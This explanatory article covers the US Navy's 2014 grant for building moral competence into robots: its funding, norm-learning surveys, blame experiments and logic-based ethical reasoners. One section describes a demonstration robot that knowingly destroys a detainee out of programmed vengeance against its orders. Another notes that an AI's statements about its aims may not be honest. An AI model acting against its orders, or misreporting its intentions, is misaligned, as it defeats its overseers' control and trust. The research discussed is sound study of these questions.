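# The US Navy's 2014 grant for building moral competence into robots

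## What the Navy asked for and whom it funded

In 2014 the US Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds science for the Navy and the Marine Corps, began paying for a university project called Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, led the project, working with Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Selmer Bringsjord, the head of cognitive science at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI). The team wanted to work out how people learn and use moral rules, then give a robot some of the same abilities.

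In this work, a norm is a rule that a community expects its members to follow, such as a duty, a permission or a prohibition. The team uses "moral competence" to mean the abilities to learn norms, reason with them, act on them and talk about them. In the Tufts press release, *Teaching robots right from wrong* (2014), Scheutz described these norms as "the laws and societal conventions on which humans tend to agree". This makes human agreement the standard and leaves aside what is really right. Malle and Scheutz wrote in a 2015 paper that they meant to list what ordinary people expect of one another and did not claim to determine what "true" moral competence is.

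Cognitive architecture is a more ambiguous term. In robotics it means software that joins perception, memory, reasoning, language and action in one agent. The Tufts laboratory already ran its robots on such software, called DIARC. In its request for proposals, however, ONR defined cognitive architectures as computational theories of how the human mind represents and processes things. A team could therefore make an architecture better at running robots without making it a better theory of the mind.

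### The call

The money came through the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), a Defense Department programme of multi-year grants for basic research by university teams. The department defines basic research as the search for fundamental knowledge "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". The Office of Naval Research (ONR) repeated that definition in *Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative*, which opened the fiscal 2013 competition in 2012. ONR added that the grants would be unclassified and open only to US universities.

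It would be unfair to fault the project for not putting a robot on a ship, but the Navy did hope for something usable in the end. In its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013), the Navy wrote that MURI projects speed the move from basic research to practical applications. It planned to spend about $88 million on the programme in fiscal 2013. A project at $1.5 million a year would take less than 2 per cent of that.

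The competition had 23 topics, most of them in the physical sciences. Topic 23, "Computational Foundations of Moral Cognition", fills a single page, after topics on acoustic metamaterials and on memory during sleep. ONR started from recent psychology. Researchers were finding that moral judgment draws on abstract reasoning with everyday ideas about the mind, on emotional reactions, and on the ability to foresee what an action will lead to. ONR wanted a team to put these findings in enough order that programmers could build them into a cognitive architecture. Its request comes down to five things that a reader can check:

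1. The system should make commonsense moral judgments, especially where norms such as the rules of warfare do not settle on one course of action.
2. It should explain those judgments in everyday terms.
3. The team must demonstrate its results in a proof of concept.
4. The demonstration might involve planning around wounded or injured teammates, for instance during damage control aboard ship or the evacuation of casualties from the front line.
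5. The team might find out whether people trust a system more if it reproduces some of the variation in human moral judgment and gives commonsense explanations. The comparison is with a system that applies a strict utilitarian calculus (always choose the best total outcome) or an equally strict set of permissions, obligations and prohibitions.

Of these requests, only the proof of concept was compulsory. Judgment and explanation made up the stated objective, while the casualty scenarios were examples that a team could replace with others. ONR called the trust question "an area of intense interest" but listed it among suggested research areas. It also told all applicants that the topic descriptions were not meant to restrict their approach, so a team could have left the trust question unanswered without breaking the terms, though this would have disappointed ONR.

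The trust question is also hard to test because ONR combined two features, human-like variation and commonsense explanation, and compared the combination with strictness. If people trusted the human-like system more, the experimenters could not tell which feature was responsible unless they also tested systems that had only one of the two. ONR gave no reason for thinking that variation might help. One possible reason is that people distrust a machine that treats a hard case as an easy one.

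### Bello's programme at ONR

Paul Bello, who directed cognitive science at ONR, was the topic chief and took applicants' questions. He described the wider programme in slides for a talk (Bello, in *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*). His long-term aim was robots and software teammates that could hold a conversation, work out what the people around them believe and intend, and make moral judgments. He argued that moral considerations arise throughout military operations, not only in surveillance and the use of lethal force, and gave disaster relief, search and rescue, and medical robots as examples. Earlier researchers had turned regulations, rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict into formal rules. Bello called the results "point solutions" with nothing like general moral competence or common sense.

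On the same slides he presented the research as a direct response to Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. But the department issued the directive on 21 November 2012, and ONR had asked for first-round proposals on moral cognition, under Topic 23, by 9 October. Bello may well have known that the directive was coming.

Bello gave Defense One a plainer reason in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals* (Tucker, 2014). Self-driving cars were already on the road in several states, he said, and researchers were "playing catch-up" on the ethics and the law. He did not want the same to happen in a military setting where lives were at stake. He expected broader use in first response, rescue and medicine, but would not take robots in a combat theatre "completely off the table".

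Bello was fairly close to the people he funded. Malle provided his slide on blame, and after Bello moved to the US Naval Research Laboratory, he wrote a paper with Malle and Scheutz, two of the grantees. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* considers how people represent, activate and learn norms. Bello's view of how the project went would therefore not be independent.

### Money and dates

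ONR capped awards under Topic 23 at an average of $1.5 million a year for five years, with at most six funded faculty members. The maximum was therefore $7.5 million, the same sum that Tucker reported in May 2014, so Tucker's figure could be either the amount ONR agreed with the universities or just the ceiling.

ONR did not commit the whole sum at the start, because MURI grants had a three-year base period and a two-year option. If spending was even, $4.5 million would have been for the base period and $3 million would have depended on the option. ONR seems to have exercised the option. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021), by RPI researchers, thanks it for a "6-year MURI grant", which is one year longer than the programme's maximum term. The extra year may have been an extension without extra money, which funders often give universities.

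The grant's start date is less clear. ONR set deadlines of 9 October 2012 for white papers, the short first-round proposals, and 10 December for full proposals. On 31 May 2013 the Department of Defense (2013) announced 15 Army and Navy awards worth $105 million, all subject to negotiation with the universities. Tufts and RPI issued their press releases on 9 May 2014, and the Tufts HRI Lab, Scheutz's human-robot interaction laboratory, gives 2014 as the year of the award. The grant number, N00014-14-1-0144, is consistent with that year, because the second group of digits in a Navy grant number is the fiscal year.

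The team almost certainly did not win the 2014 competition. The Department of Defense's *DOD to Award $167 Million in Research Funding* lists the winners of that round, and the moral-competence project is not among them. Tufts appears only as a partner in a Stanford project on plasmas.

The evidence that the grant came from the 2013 competition is circumstantial, but there is a good deal of it. The project's subject matches Topic 23, its programme officer was the topic chief, its reported budget equals the cap, and the Tufts laboratory filed its web page under "muri13". Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder, then Chief of Naval Research, expected eight ONR awards in fiscal 2013, and ONR had offered eight topics. According to the U.S. Navy, MURI money went out only after the Pentagon had announced the winners, usually in the second half of the fiscal year, and academic teams started work over the summer.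 Some months of negotiation could therefore explain the grant's fiscal 2014 number, since that fiscal year began in October 2013.

The link between this grant and Topic 23 is a strong inference. The department published a separate list of the 2013 teams that would confirm or refute it. The five tests above apply to the team only if it was answering that call.

### The team and its plan

Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts was to write the new algorithms and build them into DIARC, so that a robot could override its own planned actions on moral grounds. This is a striking goal for a military sponsor to fund, because the robot will often be planning to carry out an order.

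In an interview with Stacey (2014) for Brown's news office, Malle said his group there was already collecting the vocabulary people use to talk about right and wrong, and making his theory of blame precise enough to program. Once the engineers had a prototype, the group would test whether people trusted the robot's judgments, found its explanations convincing, and would leave someone they love in its care. These tests come close to the Navy's question about trust, but they don't compare the robot with a strict system.

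Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute was responsible for the logic. Its *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014) describes the approach that Bringsjord and his postdoctoral researcher Naveen Govindarajulu proposed. Every decision would go through a very fast ethical check, and slower, deeper reasoning would start only when the check found a need for it. Mei Si, who models emotions computationally, would help them express states such as vengefulness in logic. The group also promised to release much of its software as open source.

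RPI's share sits a little awkwardly with the call. ONR had named strict sets of permissions, obligations and prohibitions as the thing that more human-like systems might beat, and a formal logic of obligation is a near relative of those. Bringsjord's defence was that no finite set of rules written ahead of time can anticipate every scenario "in the world of war", so the robot has to be able to reason on board. (The Tufts release carries the same sentence without the last five words.)

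Tucker also named Yale and Georgetown as recipients of the money, and the project's page lists both as part of the team. But the releases from RPI and Tufts mention only consultants from the two universities. RPI named them as John Mikhail, a law professor at Georgetown, and Joshua Knobe, a Yale philosopher who runs experiments on moral judgment.

The team planned to first isolate the main elements of human moral competence through theory and experiment, then write verifiable formal models of moral reasoning, and then build the matching mechanisms into the architecture. After that, robots would face dilemmas in front of people, make decisions and explain them. The Tufts HRI Lab promised that the project would end in "rigorous, demanding demonstrations" of robots acting ethically amid conflicting goals and competing values, which was much more than the proof of concept ONR required. The plan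 left the most informative tests until last, so a delay in any earlier step would leave less time for them.

Both releases illustrate the plan with a robot medic. Its general duty is to help wounded soldiers, but it has orders to carry urgently needed medication to a field hospital. On the way it meets a Marine with a broken thigh bone and must decide whether to stop. If it stops, it finds that the Marine may die of internal bleeding unless it applies traction by pulling the leg straight, which will cause intense pain. It must then decide whether it may inflict that pain.

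The example fits the call closely. The order and the duty to help are both valid norms, and neither determines which takes priority, so the robot has to weigh the patients waiting at the hospital against the Marine on the ground. Most people will find the question of causing pain easier, but a robot with an absolute ban on hurting soldiers would let the Marine die. Whatever the robot decides, someone will want to know why the medication was late or why the Marine was left behind. RPI's RAIR Lab used a smaller puzzle of the same kind, in which a robot obliged to help all injured soldiers finds two but has only one health pack. It cannot fully meet the obligation, but it must not freeze and help neither.

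### Which papers belong to the grant

The publication list on the project's page does not reliably show which research the grant funded. It includes a 2011 paper on robot emotion and autonomy in human-robot teams and a 2012 paper on whether to build machines with emotions, both of which predate the award. Later papers on turn-taking in speech and on teamwork in space have little to do with moral norms. The list also names Bringsjord on only one paper, so it probably omits some of RPI's work.

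Some of the groundwork also came before the grant or alongside it. When the press releases went out, RPI was already preparing to show two robots at a conference in Chicago that month, one that gives in to the temptation of revenge and one that resists it. *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014), which set out the team's framework, appeared in the same year as the award, so some of the thinking in it is probably older. Their 2015 paper lists N00014-14-1-0144 in its acknowledgements as a source of partial support, which is better evidence of funding than a place on the laboratory's list.

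## Measuring human norms and how people judge robots

Before the Brown and Tufts groups could measure moral competence, they had to decide what it consists of. In their 2014 framework, Malle and Scheutz gave it four components. The robot medic in the press releases would need all of them:

- A system of norms, with the language and concepts for talking about them. The medic knows that it has a duty to help the wounded, and what people mean when they call a breach of that duty wrong.
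- Moral cognition and affect. If a soldier blocks its path, the medic can judge whether he did so on purpose.
- Moral decision making and action. The medic stops for the Marine or drives on.
- Moral communication. The medic explains to the hospital why the medication came late.

Malle told Stacey that people normally equate moral competence with "doing the right thing", which covers only part of this list. A robot could always do the right thing and still be unable to judge others' behaviour or account for its own.

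The list does not include free will or a deep self-concept. Malle and Scheutz wanted capacities that psychologists could describe in people and engineers could try to build, and these two are hard to specify in that way. Ordinary blame may not need them either. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (2021), Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz argued that blaming an agent for a deliberate violation presupposes that it can weigh conflicting reasons and make an autonomous, justified choice. A sceptic could reply that "autonomous choice" is free will under another name. Komatsu and colleagues also conceded that no robot yet had all the abilities that blame presupposes.

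### Which actions people allow in which places

In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil proposed that human norms share a general logical format but can be learned flexibly, and that the mind stores them in a structure, activates them according to context and keeps updating them. In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (2017), Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues tested the claim about context with photographs of eight everyday scenes, including a library, a jogging path, a beach and a restaurant.

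In their first experiment, 100 people recruited online each looked at four scenes and had 60 seconds per scene to type every action that came to mind. One group listed what a person is allowed to do there, another what a person is not allowed to do, and another what a person is supposed to do. For the library, 84 per cent of those listing permissions mentioned reading, 68 per cent studying and 32 per cent being quiet. None of the seven most common permissions for the library was among the seven most common for the jogging path.

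Another 360 people judged 14 actions for each scene. Seven were the actions that people had most often listed for that scene, and seven came from the lists for other scenes. In the library, people accepted the library's own permitted actions 99 per cent of the time and the actions from other scenes 43 per cent of the time. Across all eight scenes, the figures were 97 and 66 per cent. Context clearly mattered, though people still accepted most of the actions from other scenes.

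These norms mostly concern manners, and none of the photographs showed two norms in conflict, which was the situation that interested the Navy. The published results also concentrate on permissions, although prohibitions are probably the norms that a military robot most needs to get right. Sarathy and colleagues noted that people agreed less about prohibitions and took longer to think of them, and left the subject for a separate investigation.

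### A norm as a range of belief

In a companion paper from the same year, *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle describe how a machine could learn norms from such data. They write a norm as a context, an action, and a label that marks the action as obligatory, forbidden or permissible in that context. Each norm also has two numbers between 0 and 1, written [α, β]. The lower number, α, is the evidence's support for the norm, and the upper number, β, is 1 minus the evidence's support for the norm being false.

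The numbers come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that can represent ignorance separately from disagreement. A single probability of 0.5 could mean that a robot has no evidence or that it has watched a thousand people split evenly. An interval distinguishes the two cases, because it is [0, 1] when the robot has no evidence and narrow around 0.5 when it has seen the even split. In the paper's library example, the obligation to be quiet has the interval [0.9, 1], and the ban on talking, for which the evidence is mixed, has [0.3, 0.6].

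Each new observation moves both ends of the interval by the same rule:

new value = p₁ × old value + p₂ × value from the new observation

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1 and determine how much weight the robot gives its existing belief relative to new evidence. Suppose p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.2, and a robot starts at [0, 1] because it knows nothing about whether talking is permissible in a library. One person clearly indicates that talking is fine, which counts as 1 for both ends, and the interval becomes [0.2, 1]. The next person clearly indicates that it is not fine, which counts as 0, and the interval becomes [0.16, 0.8]. The middle is now 0.48, close to an even split, and the width has shrunk from 1 to 0.64. In the opposite order, the same two observations would have produced [0.2, 0.84], because the rule gives more weight to recent evidence.

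In this example the interval narrows by a fifth with each observation, whether or not people agree. Its width therefore measures how much evidence the robot has, and its midpoint tracks how many people endorse the norm.

Sarathy and colleagues tried the method on two simulated agents that moved from a library into a boardroom. The first agent always had correct information about which room it was in. Of the people surveyed, 42 per cent said talking was permissible in the library, and the agent settled on the interval [0.27, 0.64], which contains that figure. For walking in the boardroom, which 32 per cent considered permissible, it settled on [0.21, 0.57]. It had no data on drinking in the library, so its interval correctly stayed at [0, 1].

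The second agent was unsure of its location near the doorway, so it counted what it saw there as evidence about both rooms. It ended with [0.57, 0.78] for talking in the library, an interval that is narrower than the first agent's and excludes the true figure of 42 per cent. Sarathy and colleagues predicted this effect and presented it as a success in modelling how observers come to differ. It is also a warning for anyone building a robot, because the agent that misread its surroundings became more certain and less accurate. They suggested that such an agent could compare its intervals with human consensus, but it would first have to detect that something was wrong, and they left that problem to future work.

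The "observations" in the library test were survey answers about whether an action was permissible, not a robot's observations of people. A robot in a real building would see what people do, which is a weaker guide to what they approve of. The programmer can account for this by giving less weight to unreliable sources, but in the test every source counted equally. The 2017 method is best understood as a notation with a working demonstration. Two years later, Malle and colleagues still wrote that there was "no solid cognitive or computational model available" of how people represent, activate and learn norms.

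### One miner or four

If people apply different norms to robots than to one another, researchers need to measure both. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues reported what they described as the first comparison of people's moral judgments about humans and robots, based on two online experiments with 316 people in total.

The story is a version of the trolley problem, a standard puzzle about whether to kill one person to save several. A repairman, or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", is checking the rail system in a coal mine and notices four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train continues, it will hit a wall and kill all four. Switching it onto a side rail would slow it down and save them, but the train would kill a single miner working there with a headset on. Some participants read that the agent switched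 the train, and others read that it did not.

The researchers asked about permissibility, wrongness and blame. Permissibility concerns what an agent may do, so people can judge it before the agent has chosen. Wrongness applies to the action and blame to the agent. Scheutz and Malle explained that they could pinpoint where people's expectations of robots and humans differ by keeping the story the same and changing only the agent. They said they could use the answers to set requirements for robots that can take or save lives.

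People expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice the one miner. They generally thought the sacrifice was permissible for the human too, but blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing. They blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. According to the summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023), far fewer people called the sacrifice wrong when a robot made it than when a human did, and they blamed the robot almost as much for refraining as for acting.

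In later papers the team often said that people blame robots more for inaction than for action, which slightly overstates a finding of near-equal blame. The better-supported finding is that people blame humans considerably more for acting than for not acting, but give robots little or no extra blame for acting.

### What the robot looks like

The participants had to imagine the robot from only a few words, so one might have pictured R2-D2 and another HAL. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), therefore had an artist draw a stationary computer, a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot and a man. The two robots had the same story and differed only in the drawings. The team ran three experiments, with 633, 941 and 423 people. The table shows how much more blame people assigned for acting than for not acting, in points on a slider. Negative numbers mean more blame for not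 acting.

| Experiment | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with pictures, neutral wording | +20.1 | −7.4 (mechanical) |
| 2, with pictures | +18.1 | +13.4 (mechanical) |
| 3, text only | +30.7 | 0 (no picture) |
| 3, with pictures | +17.7 | −5.1 (mechanical) |

In the first and third experiments, people judged the mechanical robot differently from the man, but their blame for the humanoid robot roughly followed the pattern for the man. Malle and Scheutz concluded that people apply a different standard only to robots that look like machines. They suggested that a mechanical appearance may make people think of a rational agent that feels little guilt.

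The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. In the first experiment, the direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Only one robot differed reliably from the human, but that does not establish that the robots differed from each other. The second experiment, the largest of the three, did not reproduce the effect, as the team acknowledged. In the third, the illustrated comparison between the man and the mechanical robot fell short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.08). The text-only comparison has a reported p of 0.031, which fits a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same statistic would give about 0.06.

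The story's wording also affected blame. When it said that the agent would "direct the train toward the single miner", the difference in blame between the human and the mechanical robot disappeared. None of the three experiments found a reliable difference between the two in judgments of wrongness. Engineers should be cautious about basing a robot's priorities on an effect that a drawing or a phrase can remove.

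Between 23 and 36 per cent of participants, depending on the experiment, refused to treat an artificial agent as a proper target of blame. Many of them set the blame slider to zero. A robot's average blame score therefore mixes ratings from people who thought it had chosen well with ratings from people who thought the question made no sense. When Malle and Scheutz excluded these participants, the main pattern remained.

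It is also unclear how much of this research the grant funded. The photograph study acknowledges the grant, but the appearance study acknowledges a different ONR grant, N00014-13-1-0269, and the paper with the two simulated agents acknowledges another, N00014-16-1-2278. The same people were doing closely related work on several Navy awards, so crediting all of it to the $7.5 million project would overstate what that project funded.

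### Replications in Japan and Finland

In an early attempt to repeat the 2015 experiment in Japan with a translated story, Takanori Komatsu did not find the American pattern. He and his colleagues later attributed this to differences in method that made the two studies hard to compare. For the 2021 study, he joined Malle and Scheutz. They had one translator put the story into Japanese and another put it back into English, so that they could correct any changes in meaning. They analysed answers from 503 Japanese participants, then ran a second experiment in Japan and the United States at the same time.

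The team expected culture to affect which norms people apply to robots, and whether people accept robots as moral agents at all, but not how people assign blame. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of the Japanese participants who read about a robot rejected it as a target of moral judgment, compared with an average of 32 per cent in earlier American studies. The norms also differed somewhat between the countries, but in both, people gave relatively more blame to a robot that failed to intervene. The team's explanation is that people can more easily imagine why a man would freeze before killing someone than why a robot would.

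This is the best support for the 2015 result, though two of its three authors also wrote the original. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), a wider comparison, suggests that culture matters more for some judgments than for others. People in the United States, Japan and Germany judged an action about equally wrong whether a human or a robot pilot carried it out. But their ratings of the pilot's moral responsibility depended heavily on whether the pilot was a human or a robot, and this gap was nearly twice as large in Germany as in the United States.

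A Finnish-led group raised a more serious problem. In the mine scenario, the robot can save more people only by acting, and can respect the ban on killing only by doing nothing. The 2015 result could therefore mean that people want robots to save as many lives as possible, or just that they want robots to act. They may want action because a repair robot that stands by while a train crashes seems useless.

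*Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) removed the option of doing nothing. In its story, two drunk motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three end up in the water. A lifeguard, human or robot, has time to save either the pair or the fisherman. Seven of the eight studies had 3,752 participants in total, and the other was a web survey of about 19,000 people.

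In the first study, 216 participants rated their approval of the robot about one point higher on a seven-point scale when it saved the innocent fisherman than when it saved the two culpable men. The gap for the human lifeguard was about 0.3 points and not significant. A robot that only counted lives would therefore have made the less popular choice. When the researchers made everyone in the water equally guilty or equally innocent, the preference reversed, and participants favored saving two people over one. Sundvall and colleagues concluded that people hold robots more strictly than humans to whichever norm stands out in the situation, and judge robots worse than humans mainly when the robots make the worst available choice.

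This explains more than the idea that people expect robots to be utilitarian does, and it fits some findings from care settings. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023) describes earlier work in which people accepted a human nurse's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a robot's, even when the reasons and consequences were the same. People accepted either nurse disobeying an order that violated the patient's autonomy.

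The Finnish results fit less well with the 2016 claim about appearance. Sundvall and colleagues found that people judged a human-like android more harshly for saving the motorboaters, whether or not the story gave it human-like intelligence. They judged a floating drone more harshly only when the story described it as intelligent. So looking human made people treat a robot more like a man in the American study and less like one in the Finnish study. The studies used different dilemmas and measures, and one used drawings while the other used descriptions. Each result could therefore be right within its own setting, but together they don't give designers a usable rule for choosing a robot's body.

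All of this concerns fictional robots. Malle and Scheutz argued persuasively that live experiments are not feasible for decisions about life and death. Vignettes can show what people expect of a robot before they meet one, which matters to anyone deciding whether to introduce it. They are much weaker evidence of how a crew would react after a real robot had let four of them die. The story also guarantees that the robot has understood the situation and predicted the outcome correctly, whereas people in a real mine would first ask whether it had.

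### Trust

None of these experiments answered the Navy's question of whether people trust a strict system less than one that judges and explains itself as people do. Participants in the mine experiments never read an explanation from the robot and judged only a single decision, which cannot show whether a system is strict or flexible.

Participants in the 2016 experiments were asked how far they would trust the agent as a workmate, how comfortable they would feel relying on it in a dangerous task, how intelligent it seemed and how well its co-workers liked it. Malle and Scheutz combined the four answers into one trust score. In the first experiment, people rated agents that diverted the train above agents that did not, even though they blamed the man more for diverting it. More blame evidently does not always mean less trust, so trust cannot be inferred from the blame results. People also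 rated the man above every artificial agent, and in the first experiment the humanoid robot scored no better than the mechanical one.

Other researchers have come somewhat closer. Sundvall and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Starr and others in which people found a robot adviser more trustworthy and reliable when it recommended sacrificing one person to save more. That result favours the strict utilitarian system that the Navy thought people might trust less, although the experiment tested a single piece of advice rather than a whole system. Experiments on end-of-life medicine published in 2025 traced part of people's preference for human doctors to the limited explanations that AI can give. This lends some support to the Navy's interest in explanation, but none to its idea that human-like variation would help. If people do hold robots more strictly to the norm that stands out, a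 robot that varied its judgments as people do might well lose their trust.

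## How the robots were to reason about norms and choose

A robot that knows what people expect of it still needs a way to choose what to do when two of those expectations conflict. The RPI group approached this problem through logical proof, and the Tufts group through planning under uncertainty.

### RPI's layered check

*Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2015) describes a four-layer system that DIARC could call on. The lowest layer does fast, shallow reasoning, like the IBM Watson software that won Jeopardy! in 2011. The robot reasons further about a moral problem only if this layer flags the situation as ethically charged. The next layer then looks for a similar past case. If that comparison is inconclusive, a slower layer tries to prove an answer in a formal logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC).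 The last layer adds reasoning about what would have happened if things had been different.

Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute had announced that every decision would go through the quick check. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledged that the system fell short of this. Their main requirement was that the ethical layers should vet every action and every change to the robot's software. To meet it, they would need control over the operating system, which they did not yet have.

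Govindarajulu and Bringsjord explained why they wanted the stricter version with the example of a care robot that receives a new module obliging it to look after a patient's needs. The designers have forbidden illegal acts. The patient needs money, and the robot has no legal way to earn any but could get some by selling drugs. Each module passes when the robot checks it separately, but a theorem prover that receives all the rules and facts together derives a contradiction. The prover does not determine which rule to give up. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggested making the fewest changes that restore consistency, which could in principle mean dropping the ban on illegal acts.

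### An obligation in symbols

DCEC is a logic for stating and proving what agents know, believe, intend and ought to do over time. Konstantine Arkoudas and Bringsjord introduced the family of logics to which it belongs in 2008, so the basic approach is older than the grant. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, used it for a trolley problem in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people, P₁ and P₂. With slightly simplified symbols, the agent's obligation is:

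O(I, now, σ, ¬∃t Holds(dead(P₁), t) ∧ ¬∃t Holds(dead(P₂), t))

O means "ought", and the four entries after it give the agent, the time, the situation and the content of the duty. The formula means "I ought now, given that I am in the trolley situation σ, to ensure that neither P₁ nor P₂ is dead at any moment t." The entry for the situation matters because simpler logics, with only a bare "ought", lead to well-known contradictions.

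Knowledge and belief need special handling too. Suppose an agent knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. Moe owns the knife, but the agent does not know that Moe is the killer. If a programmer treats "knows" as an ordinary predicate, a prover can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and wrongly conclude that the agent knows Moe is the killer. RPI's ShadowProver prevents this by replacing each statement about knowledge, belief or obligation with an opaque symbol before it passes a problem to an ordinary prover.

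### Side effects and means

The doctrine of double effect says that a harmful side effect may be permissible where the same harm, used as a means, is not. John Mikhail, the project's consultant from Georgetown, had already written one of the first careful accounts of it, though not in a form that a computer could apply. In RPI's version, an action passes if it meets five conditions:

1. The action is not forbidden.
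2. Its net benefit exceeds a set threshold.
3. The agent intends good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. The agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to act this way.

In one scenario the agent can save P₁ and P₂ by switching the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person, P₃. In another the agent can save them only by pushing P₃ in front of the trolley. The researchers did not class either action as forbidden. They scored each death as −1 and set the threshold at 0.5, so one death instead of two is enough of a benefit. For the third condition, the prover derives an intention to save P₁ and P₂ from the agent's belief that it ought to save them. It cannot derive an intention to kill P₃, so the program treats the agent as not having one.

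The fourth condition separates the two actions. The program deletes all its information about the people and objects involved in the harm, then checks whether the benefit still follows. If P₃ did not exist, switching the trolley to the side track would still save P₁ and P₂. The agent could not save them by pushing, because there would be nobody to push in front of the trolley. P₃'s death is therefore a side effect of switching, but a means of saving the others when the agent pushes.

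ShadowProver confirmed the first and third conditions for both actions in a total of 0.57 seconds. It took 0.49 seconds to confirm that switching met the fourth condition and 0.055 seconds to find that pushing did not. Each simulation of the trolley's path took 0.6 to 1.1 seconds. The prover thus established that switching is permissible and pushing is not, given the formulae the researchers wrote, 39 for the first scenario and 38 for the second. They also wrote in the duty to save the two people, though they would have preferred the agent to derive it from something more basic.

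They left out the fifth condition because it requires reasoning about situations that did not occur, which is hard to compute. They also conceded that their test for means was "far from perfect", because it gives odd results when the same object appears in both effects. This is a problem for the robot medic, because traction both hurts and helps the same Marine. If the program deletes the Marine, it may be unable to derive the benefit, and would then class his pain as a means of saving him. Whether this happens depends on how the programmer words the benefit.

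The trolley program also could not handle uncertainty. *Strength Factors* (2017) proposed a system for adding that ability. Speed is harder to fix, because no procedure can always determine whether a conclusion follows in first-order logic, and DCEC is more expressive than first-order logic. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord were "cautiously optimistic" because people who verify software face the same difficulty and usually manage. Two years later, in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019), Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler were still sketching an algorithm for parts of the task.

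The method also requires access to the robot's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote that nobody could verify a black-box system this way, and that asking it what it intends means relying on its honesty. The same objection applies to a robot that runs on a large language model, because the text the model produces about its aims doesn't give direct access to them.

All of this ran in simulation. The 2017 paper acknowledges ONR without naming a grant, and the Tufts HRI Lab does not list it among the project's publications, so its link to the $7.5 million grant is likely but unproven.

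### Revenge and the single health pack

RPI used physical robots for its revenge demonstration in 2014. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019) reproduces pages of the original paper, which lists the MURI grant as the sponsor. The subject was akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment. The original paper defines an akratic agent as one that believes it ought to do one thing, does something incompatible because it desires to, and later believes it should have done the first.

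The main robot, which the researchers called Robert, was a Nao, a small commercial humanoid. In the story, enemy machines called sparkbots have knocked Robert over before, and it has orders to detain any it meets but not harm them. In the first sequence, Robert captures a sparkbot and proves that it ought not to destroy its prisoner, but it acts on its desire for revenge and destroys the sparkbot anyway. In the second, RPI's ethical layers control Robert, and it holds the prisoner unharmed.

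The researchers wrote both the temptation and the rule against it, so the rule's ability to override the temptation is unsurprising. Their account of how such behaviour might arise by accident is more useful. Robert starts as a rescue robot with a self-defence module. Its handlers later add a module for managing detainees, after a check that appears to show it is safe. As with the care robot, the combination causes the problem. The demonstration does not show how often the layers would catch a conflict that nobody had planned.

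The puzzle of two injured soldiers and one health pack ran only in PAGI World, a two-dimensional simulator that the RAIR Lab built. Other researchers had recently shown a robot with very simple ethics that could not decide between two people in danger and let both die. RPI's simulated robot uses DCEC to recognise that it cannot meet both obligations. It first looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack in half, that satisfies its obligations well enough. If it finds none, it forces itself to choose. This prevents paralysis, but the lab's description gives no principle for deciding which soldier to help.

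### Planning when norms conflict

The Tufts planner is designed for robots whose actions do not always have the intended results. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) objected that most logical methods assume a predictable world. They also pointed out that in standard logics of obligation, two conflicting duties imply that everything is obligatory.

The researchers describe the robot's world as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities. They write norms in linear temporal logic (LTL), which can express what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. For example, "Always keep the rooms clean" becomes **G** roomsClean, where **G** means "at all future times". They also give each norm a weight for its importance.

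The program turns each norm into an automaton, a small machine that tracks whether events so far are compatible with the norm. It then combines the automata with the MDP, so that every state records both the condition of the world and the standing of each norm. At each step the robot may suspend a norm, which freezes that norm's automaton and incurs a cost:

cost of a norm = weight × the sum of γᵗ over every step t at which the robot suspends it

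Kasenberg and Scheutz set the discount factor γ at 0.99, so later violations count slightly less than earlier ones. The program looks for the plan with the lowest expected total penalty across all norms.

Suppose a library robot must stay silent in the reading room (weight 2) and must answer when someone asks it a question (weight 3). A visitor asks a question that takes four steps to answer. Answering immediately carries a penalty of 2 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97), or about 7.9. The robot could instead lead the visitor silently to the lobby and answer there. If the lobby is two steps away, the penalty is 3 × (1 + 0.99), or about 6.0, so the robot goes to the lobby. If it is three steps away, the penalty rises to about 8.9, so the robot answers immediately. The robot may therefore violate the more important norm if that violation is short enough.

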